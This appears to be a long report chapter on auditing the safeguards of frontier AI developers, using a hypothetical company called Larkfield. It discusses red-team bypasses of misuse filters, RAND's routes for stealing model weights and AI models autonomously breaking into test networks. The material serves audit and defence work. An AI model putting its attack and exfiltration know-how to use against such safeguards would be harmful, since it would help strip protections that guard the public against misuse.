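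Managers may conclude that their safeguards are inadequate before any auditor does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause was meant to help safety and security measures keep up with development. According to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Anthropic had already judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release in April, limited it to a small group of defensive cybersecurity partners, and widened access in July.

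The pause resembles a Section 404(a) assessment in which managers report a weakness in their own controls. An auditor could easily check release records to see whether Anthropic kept to the pause. To judge whether Anthropic had a good reason to end it, the auditor would need Anthropic to write down beforehand how much expert effort the improved filters must withstand.

### The opinion that the evidence allows

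Suppose Larkfield's auditor hires six specialists to attack the filter in June 2027. An opinion that the filter "effectively prevents serious help with biological weapons" would go far beyond what their work could show. An honest version might read:

> From 1 to 20 June 2027, six outside specialists spent 560 hours trying to get Model L, running version 24 of its misuse filter, to give serious help with biological weapons, as Larkfield's published criteria define it. They used ordinary customer accounts and could see which requests the filter blocked. They found two reusable bypasses, the first after 31 hours. Larkfield then introduced version 25. On 28 June both bypasses failed against that version, and the team found no others in a further 40 hours. We give no opinion on what other people, more time or later versions would reveal.

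The team's failure to find a bypass in the last 40 hours is only weak evidence that version 25 is harder to beat than version 24. The team had found two bypasses in 560 hours, or one per 280. At that rate, it would have had an 87 percent chance of finding nothing in 40 hours even if version 25 were no harder to beat. For a 95 percent chance of finding a bypass at the old rate, the team would need about 840 hours. That would take six people working full time three and a half weeks, and Larkfield's weekly changes would have replaced version 25 by then.

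Freezing the filter during the test would delay fixes that protect real users. Larkfield would do better to pay for continuous testing and have the auditor report the results for each version and how long Larkfield took to fix each bypass.

### Whether to call it assurance

The argument for using the word is that this narrow opinion meets the attestation standards. The auditor can check who the testers were, how long they worked, which version they attacked and what they found, and could discover that a claim about any of these was false. Other industries also rate the protection they sell by the effort needed to defeat it. In the United States, a safe with a TL-30 rating has withstood expert testers using specified tools for 30 minutes of working time. Insurers and jewellers find the rating useful even though they know burglars could still open the safe. Knowing whether a filter lasts 10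 minutes or seven hours is useful too.

Unlike a safe's door, an AI system's safeguards can change after the test. One person's jailbreak can also spread to thousands of users in a day, whereas a burglar who opens one safe still has to work on the next. Finally, a safe's rating depends on a standard that fixes the testers' tools and time. AI testing has no such standard, so a developer could buy 20 hours of testing from a weak team and truthfully publish a clean result.

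Critics can also point out that a board or a government wants to know whether a terrorist would fail, and the auditor's opinion doesn't establish that. Many readers will think it does if it is titled "assurance report". The auditor can reasonably give assurance that the test took place as described and produced the stated results. Using the word "assurance" for the filter itself would be misleading, especially since the UK AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

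## Testing the security of model weights

Larkfield's filter, user vetting and monitoring work only while Model L runs on computers that Larkfield controls. If someone stole the weights, none of these safeguards would apply to the copy, and Larkfield couldn't stop the thief by suspending an account or get the copy back. An auditor's opinion on the safeguards would still be true, but it would no longer help anyone judge whether a terrorist could get help from Model L.

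Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) estimated that, besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture and computing power costing less than half a cent for roughly 750 words of output. The thief might be able to work out the architecture, which is the design that the weights fit into, from the weights themselves.

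A developer may never find out that its weights were stolen, because the originals stay in place and a spy has reason to keep quiet. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most persistent hacking groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly. The two cases involved Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024, and both became known because someone posted the weights online. A developer that knows of no theft therefore has only weak evidence that none has happened.

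### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies and used their answers to define five levels of security. Each level corresponds to a stronger attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
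| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One specialist, a few weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
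| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

If Larkfield says its weights are "at RAND level 3", the company could mean that it has the measures on RAND's list or that a crime syndicate would fail to steal the weights. An auditor can check for the listed measures, but having them all doesn't prove that the syndicate would fail. RAND warned that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

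In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The Security Level 5 Task Force has since begun writing a standard for it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people are taking part, including decision-makers at AI companies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), in May. An online edition of the standard (2026) lists 43 controls and aims for protection against the strongest states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because companies must plan those years ahead. An auditor could soon check whether a new data centre follows these requirements, well before anyone could claim that the weights inside are safe from a major power.

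### What developers claim and what outsiders have confirmed

Most developers' safety frameworks describe weight security, but they are designed to stop different attackers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. Its policy at the time was to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security roughly in line with RAND level 2 for a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Level 2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

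Outsiders have publicly confirmed very little. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker noted that nobody publicly states which levels AI companies have reached and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. The best recent evidence is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, days after Anthropic announced a pause meant partly to let its security catch up. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two unnamed people told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below RAND level 3.

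An auditor couldn't rely on that report because it doesn't identify the reviewers' tests or the systems they covered. It also leaves open whether security reaches level 3, which matters most to anyone worried about criminals. A company at that level should usually withstand a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee, while one just below it may not. But the report does fit RAND's view that defending against states takes much more than good commercial security.

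### What SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates establish

Technology companies often answer questions about security with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Outsiders do real work to produce both, but neither establishes that an attempt to steal a model's weights would fail.

A SOC 2 report is an attestation by an accounting firm, under the same American standards that would apply to Larkfield's filter claim. The accountants compare the company's controls with general criteria for security, and the company can add criteria for other areas, such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the accountants' tests and any exceptions.

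A Type 2 report could therefore give good evidence that Larkfield removed former employees' access on time. But Larkfield decides which system the report covers. It might choose the service its customers use and leave out the research computers, which also hold copies of the weights. If a cloud company runs the data centre, the report may exclude that company's controls too. The criteria require Larkfield to restrict access but don't specify what kind of attacker it must withstand, and the accountants don't have to test the safeguards by trying to steal the weights.

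ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls for them, and reviews and improves this process. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The standard lists 93 reference controls, and the company may leave some out if it explains why. Larkfield could still earn the certificate if its managers followed the proper steps in deciding that theft by a foreign state was unlikely and accepting the risk.

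RAND's overview of its five levels cites several outside standards but neither of these. Level 3 calls for the measures in NIST SP 800-171, the US rules for contractors that handle sensitive government information. Level 4 calls for compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest ordinary security standard for cloud services sold to US agencies, and level 5 calls for protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence. Larkfield's auditor could reuse the tests behind a SOC 2 report if those tests covered every system that holds the weights, but would have to add tests of the routes an attacker could use to steal them.

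### The routes a thief could take

RAND listed 38 attack routes in nine categories. The table gives an example from each category and the best evidence an auditor could get about it.

| RAND's category | Example | Best evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a flaw in software that the company hasn't updated | Inspection for known flaws, an attack exercise for others |
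| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | Attack exercise |
| Undermining access control | Using a backdoor hidden in an encryption product | Secret knowledge, in most cases |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection | Inspection |
| Attacks specific to AI | Training an imitation on the model's answers | Inspection of usage limits, and planted accounts |
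| Unusual access to data or networks | Reading the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off | Secret knowledge, in most cases |
| Physical access | Getting into the data centre | Attack exercise, except for armed raids |
| Supply chain | Tampering with equipment before delivery | Inspection of suppliers, then secret knowledge |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or blackmailing an employee | An exercise that gives testers an employee's access |

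Strength against one category doesn't make up for weakness against another. If Larkfield guards its main data centre perfectly but an engineer leaves a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, a thief will take that copy.

A thief can also get much of a model's value without touching the stored weights. In distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported in September that three US agencies had accused six China-based AI companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. All 60 requirements in Larkfield's security standard could be in place while this happened, so Larkfield's claim has to specify whether it covers distillation as well as copying of the weights.

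A rival might also steal the know-how behind a model and use it to build its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to this know-how and finds 44 attack routes. Someone can pass on some of these insights in a short conversation, which limits on outgoing data would not stop.

### Controls that an auditor can inspect

The auditor should start with a list of every copy of the weights. Larkfield will supply one, but the auditor also needs to search storage systems, backups and staff computers for files of the right size that aren't on it. The auditor can then compare the people who have access to each copy with the people who need it. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others thought so small a number was unnecessary or impractical. An auditor can check whether Larkfield keeps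 to the limit it chooses, but can't cite an agreed rule to show that the limit is low enough.

Anyone with the encryption keys can decrypt the weights, so the auditor can check that Larkfield stores the keys in a separate, dedicated system and that no single employee can export them. To test this directly, the auditor can have an authorised employee request an export without the required second approval and see whether the system refuses. The auditor can test the logs by opening a protected file at a known time and looking for the entry. Someone with an administrator's access should then try to delete that entry, to see whether they can.

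Limits on outgoing data work because the weights of a frontier model are large. Suppose Model L's weights take up 2 terabytes. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief could send them out in less than six hours. If Larkfield limited the flow to 1 megabyte per second, the same theft would take about 23 days, giving the security team much more time to notice. The auditor can try to send out a dummy file of the same size and record how far it gets. RAND's experts disagreed about this control too. Some called it an incredibly useful preventive tool, and others said it was ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate work.

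An inspection can easily miss systems that nobody thought to include. Attackers who breached the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Auditors could have found every company machine fully updated and still missed the problem.

### Controls that need an attack exercise

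The auditor needs a team that tries to break in, because paperwork can't show whether a help-desk worker will reset a password for a convincing caller, or whether an intruder could combine three minor flaws to reach the weights. RAND's level 3 list includes useful conditions for this exercise: an elite outside team that has substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and that also tests what an insider could do. Level 4 adds team members with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, and both manual and automated attempts to extract the weights.

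Testers must obey the law, so they can't blackmail an engineer or threaten a guard. Larkfield can instead give them a real employee's access and see how far they get. This shows how much damage a bribed employee could do, but not how easy it would be to find one willing to take a bribe.

The exercise should also test whether Larkfield notices the attempt. If the security team knows the dates, it will watch more closely than usual, so only a few senior people should know about the exercise. The auditor should record when staff first raised an alarm and whether they would have stopped the copying in time.

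### Attacks that depend on secret knowledge

Some attacks depend on knowledge that states keep secret. An intelligence agency may hold a stock of zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. It may also have tampered with hardware before the developer bought it. RAND identified eight attack routes that are probably open to states but not to attackers at levels 1 to 3, and assumed that states also have methods unknown to the experts it interviewed.

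Those experts largely agreed about what levels 1 and 2 require but disagreed fundamentally about the top levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Since leading experts could look at the same company and reach opposite conclusions, "secure against the most capable states" isn't yet measurable in the attestation standards' sense. An auditor could still attest that Larkfield's network is physically disconnected from the internet, because anyone competent can check that.

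### What a clean attack exercise establishes

Suppose the testers fail to copy Model L's weights. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely they were to succeed if a way in existed.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 300 have a weakness that would let a particular attacker steal the weights. If an exercise finds a working route 60 percent of the time when there is one, it will expose 180 of the 300 vulnerable companies and miss 120. The 700 companies without the weakness will also pass, so 820 companies will get a clean result. Of those, 120, or about 15 percent, are vulnerable, compared with 30 percent of the original group.

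If the exercise instead finds a working route only 10 percent of the time, it exposes 30 vulnerable companies and misses 270. About 28 percent of the 970 companies with a clean result are then vulnerable, only slightly below the 30 percent of all 1,000 companies.

If p is the chance of a weakness before the exercise and d is the chance that the exercise finds it, the chance of a weakness after a clean result is p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p). The figures below apply this formula to assumed values. The 80 percent row might apply to a state attacker.

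| Chance of a weakness before the exercise | After a clean exercise that finds 60% | After a clean exercise that finds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 28% |
| 80% | 62% | 78% |

If one exercise finds no working route to the weights, the chance that a route exists falls from 30 percent to 5 percent only if the team would find an existing route about 88 percent of the time. Two exercises that each have a 60 percent chance of finding an existing route would lower the chance to about 6 percent if both found nothing, but only if their chances of missing it are independent. Teams with the same training and tools will often miss the same things.

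The auditor can't measure d directly but can estimate it by planting weaknesses and counting how many the team finds. If the team finds six out of ten, the best estimate is 60 percent, but with so few trials the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. The chance of a real weakness after a clean result would then be between about 5 and 24 percent. The auditor also can't plant a type of weakness that only an intelligence agency knows about, so a team might find nine out of ten planted weaknesses and still have almost no chance of finding the route a state would use.

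An auditor therefore shouldn't put a figure such as 15% in an opinion as though someone had measured it. The calculation is more useful before the exercise, when Larkfield's board is deciding whether to pay for it. If the board can't explain why the testers would probably find a weakness if there were one, a clean result will be very weak evidence that the weights are secure.

### Cheaper attacks and old opinions

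A change in attackers' tools can make an opinion out of date even if Larkfield changes nothing. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the clearest example so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. The institute's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had none. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with SpecterOps, a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

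| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 out of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 out of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help. They came up with theories, tested them, and wrote or fixed the software they needed, which the institute said was new compared with its earlier networks. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

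Stealing weights from a real developer should be harder than succeeding in this test. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Because the test had no defenders, it also can't show whether a model could move terabytes of weights out of a data centre before somebody noticed.

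But the result is still a good reason to be wary of old audit opinions. Suppose Larkfield's network had been as well defended as Zero Energy, and its testers had used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in July 2026, as their only attacker. They would have reported a clean result because their tool was too weak to break in. By September OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy in every completed run.

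The institute's measurements suggest how fast this happens. It estimates how long a cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, AI models can complete with 80 percent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the tasks would be about 2.4 times as long after six months and almost six times as long after a year. Newer models have since exceeded this projection.

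Once attackers download a model and run it themselves, nobody can monitor their use of it as OpenAI can on its service. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the best downloadable models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on the AI Security Institute's older network. If that gap holds, criminals could have something like GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities by the middle of 2027, around the date of Larkfield's claim. The institute cautions that its results don't predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in performance. Prices are also falling, and The Decoder reports that one long test run cost about $85 with a leading Anthropic model and $1.19 with the cheapest downloadable model, although the cheaper model isn't necessarily as capable.

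Larkfield's claim describes an attacker with ten skilled people, $1 million and six months. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs against a network like Zero Energy. The same budget buys a much stronger attack than it did a year earlier, so the claim should also name the AI models that the testers used.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an assumption stops holding. Larkfield's opinion, for example, might lapse when any available model breaks into a reference network that the testers' models had failed to break into. Weekly retests at $168 each would cost less than $9,000 a year in model usage, though Larkfield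 would still need people to set up the tests and fix any weaknesses found.

### What an auditor could sign

The auditor's safest choice is to attest only to process, for example that Larkfield met all 60 requirements of its security standard throughout the period. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would work much like this, since the bill requires each developer to explain in its framework how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer.

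A process opinion is useful because many attackers still rely on ordinary mistakes. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported in November that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. An auditor who finds a forgotten copy of the weights or a missing software update may prevent a real theft. However, the developer chooses the requirements, and readers may take "met all 60 requirements" to mean "secure".

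The auditor could also report on an attack exercise that imitates a named attacker, as in Larkfield's revised claim, so that readers can judge whether that attacker resembles the ones they fear. A board worried about extortion gangs would learn something useful, but a government worried about a foreign intelligence service would learn much less. As a test of security against such a service, the exercise is closer to the one that finds a route 10 percent of the time.

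Government testers with security clearances could improve those odds, because they may know methods that no private firm does. The NCSC's review of Zero Energy shows that a state agency can contribute expertise to a published test. But cleared testers might be unable to tell the auditor what they tried, and an auditor can't responsibly give an opinion based on work they can't examine. If the testers got in through a zero-day that their government's intelligence service uses against other targets, officials might not want Larkfield to learn of the flaw and fix it. A foreign government or customer might also doubt a clean result from Larkfield's own government. The testing agency would do better to issue a separate statement under its own name than to have the auditor adopt its conclusion.

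The auditor could instead decline to give any opinion on weight security. This would be right if Larkfield insisted on claiming that its weights are "safe", or refused access to the systems that hold them. As a general policy it would be wasteful, because the auditor would also give up the checks on access, keys, copies and logs, where the evidence can be good.

Larkfield's auditor should attest to process, report the exercise against a named attacker, and expressly decline to conclude anything about states. The scope paragraph might read:

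> We examined whether Larkfield met the 60 requirements of its security standard for every copy of Model L's weights that we or Larkfield identified. We also examined the conduct and results of a test in which ten outside specialists tried to copy the weights with $1 million, six months, one employee's access and the AI models listed in the appendix. We give no opinion on whether a state, or an attacker with more capable AI models, could copy the weights.

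Without the last sentence, many readers would assume that the opinion covers the attackers they fear most. Larkfield might still dislike the sentence, since customers and journalists will quote it. The words "that we or Larkfield identified" are needed because the auditor can't rule out a copy that someone has deliberately hidden. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

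## Grading the failures and writing the opinion

By the end of August 2027, Larkfield's auditor has three failings to grade. An engineer switched off the misuse filter for six hours in April. Four employees could still open the model weights months after moving to other jobs. In May, Larkfield released a new version of Model L even though its red team had reported a way past the filter.

### How financial auditors grade a failing

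The PCAOB standard has three grades.

| Grade | Definition | Whom the auditor must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to need the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | Management and the audit committee |
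| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time | Management, the audit committee and, through the published opinion, investors |

The grade depends on how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. The term "reasonable possibility" comes from the accounting rule on lawsuits and other uncertain losses, which sorts events into probable, reasonably possible and remote. Anything more likely than remote counts, and the auditor doesn't have to estimate a percentage. The misstatement doesn't have to have happened yet. If any clerk can change a supplier's bank details, that may be a material weakness even though nobody has stolen anything.

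The auditor can grade a weak control's failure as less severe if another control is precise enough to catch a material error. A manager who compares each month's payments with the budget might notice a missing $50 million but not a missing $2 million. If $2 million would be material, the manager's review does not compensate for the weak control. The auditor must also consider failures together, because several small ones that affect the same account can add up to a material weakness.

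Some discoveries are warning signs in themselves, including fraud of any size by senior managers and poor oversight of the company's reporting by its audit committee. At Larkfield, a head of safety falsifying even a minor test result would be the equivalent of such fraud.

### The opinions an auditor can give

If the auditor finds no material weakness, the opinion is unqualified, or clean. One material weakness makes it adverse, even if managers found and disclosed the problem themselves, because the opinion is about the controls, not the managers' honesty. If managers left the weakness out of their own report, the auditor must describe it and its actual and potential effects.

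Section 404 audits have no option between a pass and a fail for a company with one bad control. ISAE 3000, the international attestation standard, allows a qualified conclusion, which approves everything "except for" a stated problem. That would suit a fault in one minor product, but it would be misleading for a hole in Larkfield's main filter, since attackers would use the hole.

An auditor who can't do the necessary work must either withdraw from the audit or disclaim an opinion, which means stating that they give none and explaining why. Under the PCAOB standard, this applies even if managers only refuse to confirm in writing that they have disclosed every deficiency they found. A disclaimer may not list the tests the auditor completed, because readers might take the list for partial approval. But it must describe any material weakness the auditor already found, so a company can't hide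 one by cutting off access afterwards.

An auditor's withdrawal can attract much less publicity. A listed company must report its auditor's resignation to the SEC, but Larkfield is private and the White House Accord does not require it to tell the public. Its contract with the auditor should therefore require Larkfield to announce a withdrawal.

### Where the scale breaks down

If a failing created a 0.1 percent chance each year that someone would use Model L to kill 100,000 people, an accountant might well call that chance remote. The failing would then not be a material weakness, however many people could die, even though the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. If six developers each ran the same independent risk for ten years, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 6 percent (1 − 0.999^60).

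Grading by severity alone would be no better. Almost any failure in a misuse filter could contribute to a disaster, so a late signature on a form would get the same grade as a disabled filter. Every developer would receive an adverse opinion every year, and their boards would not learn what to fix first.

Auditors could partly solve this by grading the chance of an event earlier than the catastrophe itself. Financial auditors consider the chance of a wrong figure in the accounts, not the chance that a pensioner loses her savings because of it. For Larkfield, the equivalent event is an attacker receiving an answer that contains serious help. That is much more likely than mass deaths, so auditors would rate fewer dangerous failings as remote risks.

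But every filter misses something. Larkfield's own claim allows for up to one in twenty disguised answers getting through, so there is always a reasonable possibility that an attacker gets one. The auditor still needs to know how much failure is acceptable.

### Setting a risk limit in advance

Aviation and nuclear power have had numerical limits for decades. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, sets the limit for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. They must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts to once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. In the UK nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million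 is broadly acceptable. A yearly chance of 0.1 percent is ten times the 1 in 10,000 limit, and a limit for mass deaths should presumably be stricter than the nuclear one.

Most AI developers instead set capability thresholds, which determine when a model needs stronger safeguards but not how much risk may remain once those safeguards are in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for having no explicit risk tolerance and recommends that it state the most risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly complains that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" have no numbers behind them.

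Many developers also rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, and they choose different baselines. If Larkfield compared Model L with a rival's poorly protected model, almost any failing could appear to add no risk.

As an interim step, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests describing the severity as a scenario and attaching a numerical probability to it. Larkfield's limit might be a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that Model L's help leads to a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so someone has to estimate it from its parts. US regulators do something similar with medical devices. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they consider how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to hurt a patient, and how many patients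 are exposed.

The figures below are invented, but the width of the ranges is realistic for a question on which experts have so little data.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious groups that try to use Model L each year | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | Intelligence agencies, suspended accounts |
| Share that get serious help despite the safeguards | 5% | 20% | 50% | Red teams, planted accounts |
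| Share of those that then kill more than 1,000 people and would have failed without the help | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Experiments with harmless stand-in tasks, biologists' judgement |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.000005 | 0.002 | 0.125 | The three rows above, multiplied |

The result ranges from one attack in 200,000 years to one in eight years. Combining all the lowest or all the highest values exaggerates the uncertainty, but even the middle estimate is 20 times Larkfield's limit. Aircraft engineers have an easier task because they can run a part for thousands of hours, and they don't face attackers who learn how to make it fail.

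An auditor could test only one of the three quantities, the share of groups that get past the safeguards. A regulator could make this workable by setting agreed values for the other two, explaining its choices, and calculating the highest share that keeps the risk within its limit. With the middle values, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year means that at most 1 percent of serious groups may get help (0.0001 / 0.01). To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would have to imitate about 300 groups without one success. That would be expensive, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attacker they imitated. Today's developers would probably fail if the testers were as skilled as the UK AI Security Institute's.

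*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Society agreed on risk limits for nuclear power but not for AI, so developers can use the language of safety engineering for thresholds that nobody can verify. The paper calls this "a veneer of safety". The objection is a good reason not to let Larkfield have the final say on its own limit, but a weaker reason to have no limit until a regulator acts, because outsiders can criticise a lax limit once it is in writing. The auditor should state in the opinion who set the limit.

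With a limit in place, the accounting definition needs only a small change. A material weakness in safeguards is a failing, or combination of failings, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the safeguards as a whole will not meet the limit. "Reasonable possibility" can keep its ordinary meaning, because the limit already reflects how bad the catastrophe would be.

### Grading Larkfield's three failings

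In this example, Larkfield's board has adopted the 1 percent limit for attackers who use its service. For the weights, the board's limit is that the criminal group described in Larkfield's claim must fail to copy them when it has one bribed employee's access.

At 2 a.m. on 9 April, an engineer fixing an outage turned off the filter and the gateway that withholds unchecked answers, then forgot to turn them back on. A colleague noticed at 8 a.m. Six hours is about 0.14 percent of the half-year, and most financial auditors would ignore an error that small. Larkfield later ran the filter over the stored answers and found nothing dangerous, but that doesn't lower the failure's grade, which depends on what could have happened.

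Model L kept refusing openly dangerous requests that morning, but disguised ones often get past refusals alone, so refusal training does not compensate for the missing filter. The auditor should ask what would have ended the outage if the colleague had not noticed it. At Larkfield, nothing would have, and the filter could have stayed off for a week, so the failing is a material weakness. If the service had been built to shut down after a minute without a filter, the same mistake would probably have been an ordinary deficiency.

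The four employees with stale access left the weights team in February. Two quarterly access reviews missed them because the reviewers' list included people who had left the company but not people who had changed jobs within it. Larkfield also requires a second employee to approve any export of the weights. The auditor uses one of the four accounts to try to export a dummy file from every known copy without that approval, and the system blocks each attempt. The auditor therefore grades the failure as a significant deficiency.

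If a single research copy had allowed the export, the failure would have been a material weakness, because a criminal group could have bribed any of the four. It would also be graded as more serious if one of the four could approve exports under a second account. Either fault might look minor alone, but together they would let one person copy the weights.

On 3 May the red team reported a bypass that worked for 12 of the 30 pathogens on Larkfield's restricted list. Company rules forbid a launch while such a finding is unresolved, but the head of safety granted an exception. Larkfield released the new version on 11 May and fixed the bypass on 20 May. The monitoring software could recognise the bypass, but analysts reviewed those alerts the next day, after the user had the answer. For nine days, anyone who found the bypass could have got serious help, so this too is a material weakness.

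It is also more worrying than the outage because the head of safety acted deliberately, whereas the engineer made a mistake. The auditor should find out whether the board committee knew about the exception. If nobody was required to tell the committee, its oversight is also weak. If the bypass had revealed only one fact of little use to an attacker, the exception might have been justified, and the auditor could have graded the failing lower.

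### Choosing the date or period

A year-end opinion in the style of Section 404 would leave out both of Larkfield's material weaknesses if the company fixed them by December. Financial auditors may also do much of their testing months before year-end and update it later. Asking staff whether anything has changed can be enough to update the test of a low-risk control, but it would be a poor way to update the test of a filter that changes every week.

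The auditor also has to deal with events between the end of the period and the day they sign the opinion. If they sign on 31 August for a period ending 30 June, the filter will have gone through about nine more versions by then. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor must give an adverse opinion if evidence shows that controls were already ineffective on the date the opinion covers, even if that evidence emerges later. If a serious new problem arises after that date, the auditor describes it in an extra paragraph.

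| Type of reporting | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Period report, for example every six months | Access reviews, user vetting, alert handling, board oversight | Partly out of date when it appears |
| Update after an event | New models, serious incidents, newly found bypasses | The company may dispute whether the event was serious enough |
| Continuous monitoring | Whether the filter is running, who can open the weights | Shows that a filter is on, not that its decisions are right |

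Brundage and colleagues recommend using all three, with periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit of a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that audits with continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. Companies that spend billions of dollars on AI can afford either kind of audit.

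Under the PCAOB's *AS 6115*, financial auditors can already issue an update between annual audits on whether a previously reported material weakness still exists. Companies choose whether to request one, so they have most reason to do so when they expect good news. Larkfield's contract should require updates after defined events, such as a new model, any period without the filter, or a reusable bypass that stays open for more than three days.

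Under PCAOB rules, the auditor's procedures are not part of the company's internal control. If Larkfield relied on the auditor's continuous monitoring software to notice that the filter was off, it would have no control of its own. Larkfield should build the alarm itself, and the auditor should test it and receive a copy of every alert.

### Publishing findings without helping attackers

An adverse opinion on financial controls must describe the weakness specifically. This rarely does much harm, because few thieves can profit from knowing that a company counts its inventory badly. But a specific description of Larkfield's bypass would tell readers how to carry it out.

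| Information | Who should receive it, and when |
|---|---|
| Type of opinion, scope, dates, who set the limits | The public, when the auditor signs |
| Which safeguard had a material weakness, how long it lasted, whether the company has fixed it | The public, usually when the auditor signs |
| How a bypass worked | The board and any regulator at once; the public only after a fix, and only if it would not help anyone attack other models |
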